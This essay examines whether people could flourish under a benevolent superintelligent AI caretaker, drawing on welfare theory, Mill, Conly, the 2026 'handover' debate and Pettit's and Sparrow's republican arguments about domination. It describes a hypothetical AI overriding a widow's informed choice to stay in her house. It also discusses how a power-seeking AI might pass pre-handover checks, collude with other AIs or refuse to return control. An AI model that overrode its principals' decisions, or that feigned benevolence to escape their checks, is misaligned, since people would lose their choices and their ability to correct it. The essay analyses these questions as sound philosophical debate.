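# Can humans flourish under a benevolent but vastly superior AI caretaker?

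## What the question asks

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, reported his prediction. Once computers had control, Minsky said, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." His timing was wrong by decades, but writers on AI still quote the remark about pets.

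Minsky was describing a disaster in which people get lucky. Suppose instead that their welfare doesn't depend on luck, because a superintelligent AI cares about them, understands them and runs the world for their good. Could people live well under it? And would it count as the kind of AI that safety researchers are trying to build?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms people at virtually everything. A caretaker AI is a superintelligence that holds decisive power over human affairs and uses it for people's good. This power distinguishes it from a program that drives a car or designs a cancer drug from start to finish, since people can still take those jobs back or decide they don't want them done. A caretaker AI would also decide larger matters, such as how to share resources and which risks people may take.

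The question also assumes three things about the AI. It is competent, so its medicines and plans work. It is stable, so its aims do not drift and no later version is less kind. And it means well, with no hidden purpose for keeping humans comfortable. These assumptions exclude deception and extinction from the discussion. They are strong assumptions, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goodwill of a system much cleverer than its makers.

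The caretaker is assumed to be benevolent because goodwill might not be enough for humans to flourish. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that solving the "Friendly AI problem" of making a superintelligence that stays sympathetic to human interests would still leave people in a position they ought to refuse. If Sparrow is right, a good deal of AI safety research could succeed completely and the outcome would still be bad. Testing this claim requires imagining that success and examining what problems remain.

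Even a benevolent and vastly superior AI may know every fact about a person without knowing what a good life is, because philosophers disagree about that and more facts would not obviously settle it. The thought experiment stipulates that the AI means well, but the people under its care may be unable to check this and would then have to take it on trust.

The worry that comfort might be bad for people, even without a hostile machine, already appeared in Darrach's article. Minsky thought that computers could "rehumanize" people by taking over routine work and tedious thinking, leaving billions free to do as they pleased. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, thought the work ethic might crumble too fast, so that masses of people "would succumb to the diseases of leisure".

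### What an aligned AI would serve

An AI is aligned when its aims and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them. These can differ, and people dispute which one alignment requires. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished several things that an aligned AI might serve. It might follow a person's instructions. It might follow their preferences, either those their behaviour reveals or those they would have if rational and well informed. Or it might serve their welfare, which *Position* (2024), a paper on human-AI alignment that tabulates Gabriel's distinctions, describes as what is best for them, objectively speaking.

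For example, an 82-year-old widow might live alone in a house with steep stairs and have an AI to run her household. On Monday she feels well and tells it to cancel Tuesday's visit from her care worker. She has forgotten that the care worker also drives her to her weekly card game, which she would hate to miss. She knows the stairs are dangerous because she has fallen on them once, but she has told everyone that she means to stay in the house.

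An AI that follows instructions cancels the visit. An AI that follows her informed preferences keeps it, or at least mentions the card game before acting. An AI that serves her welfare may conclude that she would live longer and feel happier in a good care home, and arrange the move.

All of these goals have known weaknesses. Hardly any researcher wants an AI that takes instructions literally, and Gabriel pointed out that an advanced system will meet situations for which it has no instructions. Gabriel added that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. Preferences are an unreliable guide because people sometimes want what harms them, and because their wants adapt to what is available. Welfare is a flawed goal because people aren't always entitled to what would benefit them, as when someone would gain by stealing. Gabriel chose to align AI with values, meaning moral beliefs and principles.

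A caretaker AI, by definition, serves people's welfare. The AI that moves the widow may count as aligned if alignment means doing what is good for people, but if it means doing what people want, that AI is misaligned, however happy she turns out to be.

### What makes a life go well

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls hedonist, desire and objective list theories. These theories differ on how well a comfortable life without self-direction goes.

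Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view the comfortable life lacks nothing so long as it is pleasant, and a widow who comes to enjoy the care home is no worse off for having had no say. People tend to find pleasure when they are absorbed in something else, such as a book or a game, and to miss it when they aim straight at it, so a hedonist caretaker might still have to leave people plenty to do. But self-direction would matter only as a means to pleasure, and the caretaker could drop it if it found a better means.

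The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while hiding from them that none of it is real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists reply that this intuition is a habit of mind that leads people to more pleasure in the long run. The encyclopedia treats the debate as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this thought experiment alone.

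On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, so whether people can flourish under a caretaker depends on what they want. If they want to run their own affairs, a caretaker that runs everything leaves that desire unmet, even if it fools them into thinking they are in charge. But people may stop wanting this, or never want it in the first place. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no idea what such a life would be like.

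Because of cases like the monk's, many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This revision is of limited help because, on the encyclopedia's reading, a desire theory can say people benefit only when desires they actually have are satisfied. Giving the monk a life he would have wanted if he had known more does not benefit him now. If a caretaker raised people never to want independence, this theory would provide very little basis for objecting.

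Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If autonomy is on the list, a comfortable life under the caretaker lacks a good that comfort can't replace. Whether autonomy belongs on the list is a matter of judgement, and a list without it might give no reason to object to the caretaker. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. The word "flourishing" suggests an objective list, because it means living well in a full sense that may include activity, achievement and self-direction as well as good feeling. A hedonist could fairly object that the question's wording favours list theories.

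### Agency, autonomy and interference

None of these theories covers what a caretaker may do with its knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with how others live. The second question is therefore what the widow loses, apart from any welfare, when the AI moves her.

Several words with different meanings are used to describe it. Agency is the capacity to act on one's own motives, gain competence and change one's surroundings. Autonomy is more demanding, and means governing one's own life by values and reasons that one accepts on reflection. Control over outcomes is the simplest, and means that what happens to a person or animal depends on what they do. A rat that can stop a noise by pressing a lever has control over the noise, but nobody would call the rat autonomous. A patient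 who thinks it over and then tells her surgeon to decide everything gives up control over the operation but keeps her autonomy. The care home might take away the one decision the widow cared about and still leave her a good deal of control, for instance over her meals and heating.

Human oversight is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI. It is different from agency, because a small committee could have full oversight while everyone else had hardly any agency.

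Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. Soft paternalism allows this only to make sure the person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back by force. A soft paternalist will let him cross once he understands the danger, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

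Reminding the widow about her card game corrects her ignorance, as would delaying the cancellation until she had heard the reminder. But moving her out of a house whose dangers she understands overrides an informed choice.

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism is harder to maintain with a superintelligence. Compared with it, everyone is ill informed about nearly everything, so a soft paternalist AI could find some relevant ignorance behind almost any choice and intervene. It could instead explain what it knows, which is usually enough between people. Whether that would be enough here depends on how much of the AI's knowledge a person could understand.

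A caretaker could also leave people with very little agency without overriding anyone. If it did everything first and better, people could choose freely and still find that few of their choices made any difference. Some philosophers say the harm lies in domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not that power is used. On their view, an AI with such power could harm people even if it never interfered.

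### Why kept animals are evidence

No one has ever lived under a superintelligence, and the only beings that live under the care of a far more capable species are animals in homes, zoos, farms and laboratories. Young children also depend on more capable carers, but those carers are human and the children grow up. A keeper decides what a zoo animal eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds, for reasons the animal could not understand. People in the field readily make the comparison with animals. Elon Musk has been saying for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

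Animal experiments can also separate the effect of having control from the effect of what control brings. An experimenter can give two animals exactly the same food or unpleasant noise but let only one influence when it comes. Any difference between them then comes from control itself. This would be hard to do with people over a whole life, and people already have opinions about freedom that affect what they report.

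Animals in human care can show something about agency and control over outcomes, but little about autonomy, which requires reflection on one's values. The comparison is also limited because human care is often poor or serves the keeper, as when a farmer keeps hens for their eggs. The most relevant animals are those that are well fed, healthy and safe, because they come closest to having a caretaker that means well.

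### Three answers

In November 2026 the question became a public dispute among AI companies. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at rival firms were attacking the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that people should not "surrender human free will" to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should maximise human empowerment.

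People who accept that the AI would be benevolent take three positions. Some would accept a caretaker because they think an AI wiser and kinder than any human government would look after people better than they look after themselves. Others, including Sparrow, would refuse any caretaker, however kind, and would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence. A third group would build a powerful AI but have it protect people's agency, even when it could get them a better result by deciding for them.

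Part of the disagreement is about facts. If lack of control harms a creature whose other needs are met, a caretaker that cared only about welfare would have reason to give some control back, and accepting a caretaker would begin to look like protecting agency. If lack of control does no harm, or harms animals but not people, the case for accepting a caretaker is stronger. It also matters whether people could still achieve anything worthwhile once a machine did it better.

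The three positions also differ on two points that are harder to test. One is whose judgement of a good life the AI should follow, especially once people have grown used to what it gives them. The other is whether people must be able to contest its decisions or leave its care. For those who refuse any caretaker, the answer depends almost entirely on this second point. They can agree that the widow is happier in the care home, and that she would say so herself, but still object that she had no way to stop the move.

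## The case for accepting a benevolent caretaker

Most people already leave many decisions to others. Central banks set interest rates and medicines agencies decide which drugs can be sold, and few of the people affected could check those decisions or would want to. A supporter of an AI caretaker can treat government as another such service, like surgery or air traffic control. Citizens want safe streets, honest courts and a quick response to epidemics, and they pay specialists to provide them. On this view, if a machine could do this better, anyone who wants to reserve the job for humans needs to explain why.

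The best-known recent defence of this position is *Against Against Handover*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. A handover is a deliberate transfer of authority over humanity's future from people to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one successionist, the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "an intermediary step" towards superintelligence. A handoverist in Alexander's sense still puts human interests first, and thinks that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them best.

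### Five ways to hand over

Alexander describes five arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh draws them as stops on a slider that begins at today's human rule. Most of the names come from familiar kinds of government, which give a rough idea of what people would still decide.

Kemal Atatürk built Turkey's secular republic from above. For decades afterwards, the army saw itself as the republic's guardian and removed elected governments it thought had betrayed the republic. An AI in that role would leave ordinary politics to voters as long as they stayed within a constitution it was ready to enforce. President Claude puts an AI into an existing office. If the rest of the constitution stayed the same, people would still elect a legislature and could vote the president out. A Parliament of Angels would give lawmaking to several AIs that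 could check one another, and voters would at most choose among them.

In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does nothing else. An AI with only these duties would leave people nearly all their decisions about work, family, religion and money, though they could no longer decide to go to war. It presumably sits late on the slider because an AI that nobody can overpower has to be stronger than any government. Under God, the AI would choose which decisions to leave to people, so they might keep a great many but couldn't be sure of any.

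Teslo reads Alexander as favouring a godlike AI. On this reading, once people had built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". One argument for this is that limiting such an AI's powers in advance would be either useless or harmful. A limit would be useless if it forbade something the AI would never have done, and harmful if it forbade something the AI would have done because it was better for people. Limits are therefore worth having only if people might be wrong about the AI. Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves of its alignment is meant to rule this out, but they could be satisfied and still be wrong.

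### Why an AI might govern better

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues at greater length that AIs would rule better than humans. The author, a utilitarian blogger who uses that pen name, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. The essay argues that evolution shaped people without regard for morality, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims from the start, so there is no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. A superintelligence would also be better at the hard decisions that advanced technology will bring, such as how to stop a small group from threatening everyone, or how to divide the resources of space so that rivals don't use them up in competition. Some of these decisions may have to be made faster than any human can think.

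The claim about virtue has the least evidence so far. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. But this is a judgement about how models answer questions. A person who gives thoughtful answers at a job interview may still behave badly once in charge. Nobody has yet seen an AI hold real power over people who couldn't take that power back.

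Bentham's Bulldog uses a chess analogy to argue against having the AI advise while people make the decisions. For a time, a human working with an engine could beat a stronger engine playing alone, but this is no longer true, and a complete amateur who could veto Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make him play worse. People would also tend to veto the advice they most needed. The moral errors that survive in a society are mostly ones its members don't want to correct, so an adviser who pointed them out would probably be ignored. For example, hardly anyone now takes the suffering of wild animals into account, and Bentham's Bulldog suspects that hardly anyone would even if a superintelligence recommended it.

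The chess comparison works well where people agree on the goal, as chess players agree on what counts as winning. The widow who refuses to leave her house disagrees with the AI about whether her safety or her home matters more. On a question like that, it isn't obvious that the AI should decide just because it calculates better.

Bentham's Bulldog argues for AIs that would work out what is morally best, for animals and digital minds as well as for people, and then do it. This is also not quite a defense of a caretaker. The argument rests mostly on digital minds, because there could be billions of them for every human being, and human governments might ignore their suffering as earlier ones ignored the suffering of slaves. But the essay also proposes a deal in which people could keep unfettered control of the solar system while AIs decided what happened in the rest of the universe. People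 would still govern themselves under this deal, so the argument about digital minds gives no reason to put human lives under an AI's care. The essay's points about competence and speed do bear on how well people would live.

### Mill's argument from knowledge

Modern opposition to paternalism owes much to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is never reason enough. Part of his case is about who knows what, and it can be put in steps:

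1. Interfering with a woman for her own good makes sense only if it actually does her good.
2. She cares more about how her life goes than almost anyone else does.
3. She knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can.
4. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her.
5. So when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably interfere wrongly, and a general rule against it is safer than judging each case.

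All of this is reasonable if the outsider is a Victorian magistrate, but less so if it is a caretaker AI. The thought experiment assumes that the AI cares about her, so the second step no longer favours leaving her alone. The AI would also know more than she does about her bones, her savings and her stairs, and it could study her in particular instead of relying on general assumptions. Today's models already pick up a surprising amount about individuals. Jack Despain Zhou, a critic of handover, writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model can often identify him as the author from as few as ten or twelve messages.

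Her feelings are harder for an outsider to know. She can tell directly how she feels this morning, while the AI would have to ask her. But a decision about moving house depends on how she will feel next year, which people judge less reliably. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. An AI that had watched thousands of similar moves might well predict her feelings better than she could.

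So the argument from knowledge fails against a superintelligence, at least about what will happen to a person and how she will feel about it. Mill called the likelihood of mistaken interference the strongest argument against meddling in purely personal conduct, so this failure seriously weakens his case. It does not settle how much risk her independence is worth to her, and there may be no fact about that for anyone to predict.

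Mill had other arguments that don't depend on the outsider being ignorant. He thought people use their judgement and moral feeling only when they make choices, and that these powers weaken without exercise, as muscles do. He asked what someone's worth as a human being would be if they were guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without ever choosing. He also imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for them.

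Mill came closest to discussing such a caretaker in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacked the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler if one could be sure of getting him. He granted the despot's ability and goodwill but objected to the effect on his subjects. The result, he wrote, would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

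Those who favor handing control to a caretaker can fairly reply that if making choices is good for people, a caretaker that understands this will leave them plenty of choices. People might even have more than they do now, since illness and poverty also take choices away. Mill's point about individuality would then describe how the caretaker should do its job. This reply works if the value of choosing lies in what it does for the chooser, but fails if people need choices that nobody has the power to withdraw.

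Another reply uses Mill's own exceptions. He excluded children from his principle of liberty, along with societies he considered backward, because he thought they could not yet improve through free and equal discussion. Someone who favors handing control to an AI might say that we are all children compared with a superintelligence. But Mill's test was whether people can learn from argument, and adults would still pass it if a superintelligence existed. They would no longer be equals in the discussion, at least when talking to the AI.

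### Coercion for people's own ends

The philosopher Sarah Conly went further than most critics of Mill in *Against Autonomy* (2013), which defends coercion by human governments. She started from psychological research showing that people make predictable mistakes in reasoning, such as underrating distant risks and assuming that bad luck happens to others. These mistakes often keep people from getting what they themselves want. A smoker who wants a long and healthy life is acting against that goal, and warning labels have not corrected the mistake. Conly concluded that the state may ban cigarettes, and on similar grounds may limit portion sizes or make people save for old age.

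Her paternalism is about means, so the state should stop people from defeating their own purposes but not tell them what to live for. She would allow intervention only when the conduct really runs against the person's long-term ends, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. She did not think this insults anyone, because in her view it does people no honour to treat them as better reasoners than they are.

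Critics answered that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else, and some vices of their own, so they will often ban the wrong things. A superintelligent caretaker would avoid much of this problem. Laws also restrict the rare person who has weighed the risks and prefers smoking to a longer life, whereas an AI could identify that person and leave them alone.

Conly's argument supports only a caretaker that corrects people's means to their own ends. Suppose the widow stays in her house because she wrongly thinks she is unlikely to fall again. Her own wish to stay well then counts in favour of moving her. But if she knows the odds and still wants to live at home, staying there is one of her ends, and an AI that moved her would be replacing her purpose with its own. A caretaker that chose people's ends would need a different defence, and some researchers look for one in what people would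 want if they knew more and had thought longer.

### Hinton's mother and Li's reply

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people after it became smarter than them. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because systems much smarter than people would get around any restraint. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into AI.

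Hinton's model, unlike a list of rules, depends on the AI caring about people. A good mother doesn't look for loopholes in her duty to feed her baby, and she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about the baby. An AI like this might protect its own benevolence while it rewrote the rest of itself. That possibility is a strong attraction for anyone who thinks superintelligence is coming whether people want it or not.

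Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet database helped start modern image recognition, disagreed with the idea when CNN asked her about it at the same conference. She thought it was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for "human-centered AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. She said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity.

Hinton and Li were partly answering different questions. Hinton wanted to know what could keep people alive near something far more powerful than they are, while Li was saying how people ought to live with technology. She didn't explain how to stay in charge of a superintelligence, but she had noticed a gap in Hinton's comparison of people to babies and AI to their mother. A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds when it cries, and it has no say in where the family lives. Most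 parents also want their children to stop needing them, but the people in Hinton's comparison would always be dependent.

### What Amodei wrote, and what he denies

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most detailed picture of a good life alongside very capable AI, which his company, Anthropic, is building. The title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over people who have returned to nature. Amodei suggested that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or cure most diseases, perhaps double the human lifespan, relieve much mental illness and help poor countries catch up.

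He was less sure how people would earn a living and what they would do all day. He pointed out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He thought meaning comes mainly from relationships and from projects people care about, whether or not these bring in money. His ideas about economics were only speculation. People might keep some paid work for a while, but in the long run society would need another arrangement, such as a large universal basic income. He also speculated that an economy of AI systems could give people resources according to what the AIs thought worth rewarding in them, by standards derived ultimately from human values. He warned that all these ideas had many possible problems.

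In November 2026, Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. His reason, Castro reports, was that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) adds that he thought the argument against autocracy applied word for word to government by AI. This directly contradicts the handoverist view that a good enough ruler answers the usual objections to autocracy.

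Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs. He favoured automating many jobs but thought that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop to protect employment, and that AI's work on its own successors might need limits. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he also said that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, to understand and keep hold of what matters. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, complaining that they talked about human control while selling products that automated just as much as Anthropic's.

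Not everyone believed Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh classes Amodei as ambiguous, and recalls that Amodei once named as the closest picture of a good future the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where humans live very comfortably under the care of benevolent AIs called Minds. Zhou objects to the 2024 essay, which he reads as describing a future where paternalistic machines do everything essential, and to a 2023 Anthropic slide that mentioned a "utopia ruled by God in a box".

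Mowshowitz (2026) sided with Amodei in *Being Against Handoverism*. He found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. The slide came closest to contradicting it, but he doubted that the company had fully approved it.

The chapter on government in Amodei's 2024 essay is about how AI might help democracies stay ahead of autocracies and serve their citizens better, and the essay never recommends that AI rule. But in the economy he speculated about, AIs would do nearly all the work and decide who gets what, which would give them much of a government's power. His critics have not shown that he wants to hand government over to AI. They have a stronger case that the distinction he draws between governing and doing jobs would be hard to maintain once AIs did most of the jobs.

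### How many people hold this view

Nobody has published a proper count of how many people support handoverism. Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before her essay appeared, estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. Parekh and Williams both repeat her figure. Her estimate is based on conversations in San Francisco, where supporters are probably easier to meet than elsewhere. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

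The figure also seems to include both people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence in charge and people who are resigned to it. Teslo describes both, including a laboratory employee who told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome but was "still much better" than everyone dying. Teslo herself thinks the promised utopia looks closer to a dystopia.

### Compared with what?

The argument in the employee's remark is probably the one that persuades most handoverists. A caretaker only has to be better than human rule, which has a poor record. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any society before ours avoided systematic discrimination, needless wars and torture. It would be odd if ours were the first to have made no mistakes of that size. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human judgement has improved a great deal over the centuries, but it might not improve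 fast enough to cope with superintelligence.

Mowshowitz, who dislikes handover, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the alternatives he has seen, other than not building superintelligent AI at all, are either worse or too unstable to last. OpenAI has proposed limits that would keep people in control, but he thinks none of the companies has a better plan than handover. If he is right, a person who rejects the caretaker should join Sparrow in opposing superintelligent AI itself. However, a caretaker could be the least bad option and still not give people a life they would want.

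The comparison also depends on people being able to tell a benevolent superintelligence from one that is pretending. Teslo asks how anyone could know. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people should hand nothing over to an AI with hidden motives, and proposes several checks. Before a handover, the AI should have behaved well in important situations where it could have misbehaved, or researchers should be able to read its motives from its inner workings. It should also have handled smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. Governments could require AIs from several developers to agree on a plan while investigators watch for collusion. If the handover came early, a legal procedure should let people take power back.

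These checks would catch a careless or clumsy AI. They would be less likely to catch one that wanted power and was clever enough to run the company well while it waited. AIs from different developers might share the same fault if they had similar training. Reading an AI's motives directly would give much better evidence, but the method would have to work on a mind far more complex than those of the people using it. A superintelligence that already controlled the police and the courts would give up power only if it chose to, so the procedure for taking power back is dependable only if the AI is benevolent.

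Bentham's Bulldog expects that in 500 years people will either know that they have solved alignment or be dead. But survival would show only that the AI did not have the goal of killing everyone. People could live for centuries under an AI that looked after them badly, or for its own purposes, and never know what a better one would have done. And if people are such amateurs, as in the chess comparison, that their veto would only spoil the AI's decisions, it is hard to see how they could judge whether it was acting in their interest.

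## The case that a kind master is still a master

Suppose the checks work, and people give the AI power after establishing beyond doubt that it is benevolent and will stay that way. It considers the widow's case and lets her stay in her house. She has what she wanted, but some philosophers would say she has lost her freedom because she now needs the AI's permission to live there.

These philosophers are called republicans, after the Roman republic, not the American party. The best known, Philip Pettit of Princeton University, told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a boss was what made people unfree.

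### When power counts as domination

Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997) set three conditions for domination, which Sparrow adopts. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do this arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices the other could otherwise make.

Interference covers more than force. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) also counts removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty) and misrepresenting it. An AI that locked the widow out of her house would remove an option. If it stopped her home care because she refused to move, it would replace living at home with something worse. If it showed her only flattering pictures of the care home, it would misrepresent the alternative. An ordinary offer of a reward isn't interference, since she can turn it down. But according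 to *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024), an offer nobody can reject reduces freedom as a penalty does, even if it is welcome. Much of a caretaker's interference might well consist of such gifts.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked rather than guided by whim. A thoughtful master with consistent principles still has arbitrary power if his slaves have no control over how he uses it.

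Without the third condition, the theory would imply that every trivial influence is wrong. Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society. These include speaking their minds, choosing their company and moving house, and the widow's decision is one of them.

The word "able" in the first condition is the most disputed part. The standard example is a slave-owner who means well and leaves his slaves alone, although the law lets him whip them whenever he likes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who thinks freedom is just the absence of interference has to say these slaves have a good deal of it. Republicans say they have none, because everything they do depends on his continuing to allow it.

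Pettit builds this view on those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes thought people were free if nothing stopped them doing what they wanted. Berlin replied that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so freedom must require all the doors to be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Pettit accepts this but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. If there is one, people who walk through an open door do so because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and it exists even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door and doesn't want the power to.

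Some American colonists made this argument against British taxation in the eighteenth century. They paid very little tax to Britain and could believe that Parliament was well disposed towards them. But they objected that a parliament that could take one penny could take their last, and that, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still".

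A government strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit argued in 1997 that such power stops being arbitrary when people in every part of society can effectively challenge decisions that don't reflect their interests or ideas. So a caretaker could issue exactly the same laws as a good democracy and still dominate people if they couldn't effectively challenge its decisions. Whether anyone could do so with a superintelligence is a separate, practical question.

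### Why contentment is no answer

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge whether people have enough protection. Free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Their feelings do not determine whether they are free. On Pettit's account, a timid person who fears someone with no power over her is still free, while a defiant person is unfree if she has a master who could ruin her, even if she feels no fear.

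People can live under domination without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that her employer could have had her deported at any time will rightly conclude that she was less free than she thought, though she felt fine. The republican case against a caretaker therefore doesn't depend on people feeling worse. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will ask why a loss that nobody feels is bad, and republicans can only answer that freedom has value apart from how it feels.

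The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. He objects to inferiority, which means ranking below another person in a hierarchy and requires that people recognize the difference in power. Pettit reports that Kolodny limits inferiority to relations between individual human beings, so nobody can be the inferior of a state or a company. By the same reasoning, nobody could be the inferior of an AI, and Kolodny's objection might not apply to an AI caretaker. Pettit's objection would still apply, since it covers any agent with a will.

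### Sparrow's argument

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which can be put as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

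Few people would dispute the first premise. The second follows if freedom means the absence of domination, though someone who agreed with Berlin could reject that definition. The third rests on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Sparrow's opponents can't easily deny this, because their own work assumes it. Researchers want to make a superintelligence friendly because they expect it to be too powerful to restrain.

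Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. This is a reply to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because the AI would interfere only in people's interest. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when they judged that it had stopped serving them.

The objector could instead propose an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and then carries out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, and agrees that AI can be a useful tool for people's own goals. But he thinks citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to persuade them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would follow their instructions only as long as it chose to.

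A second objection is that designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could "eat" them (his shorthand for the worst it might do) if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be an agent at all. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to differ from their own.

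Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He expects people to pander to the AI as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will respond. These predictions might be wrong if people came to trust the AI completely. The argument doesn't depend on them, though, because an AI that people trust would still be their master.

Sparrow opposes building a superintelligence for these reasons, but he concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. So other considerations can outweigh freedom, and his argument doesn't establish how strong they must be.

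### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, thinks a lot depends on whether Sparrow is right about the best case. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Luck asks whether life under a friendly superintelligence is more like the safe arrival or the hijacking.

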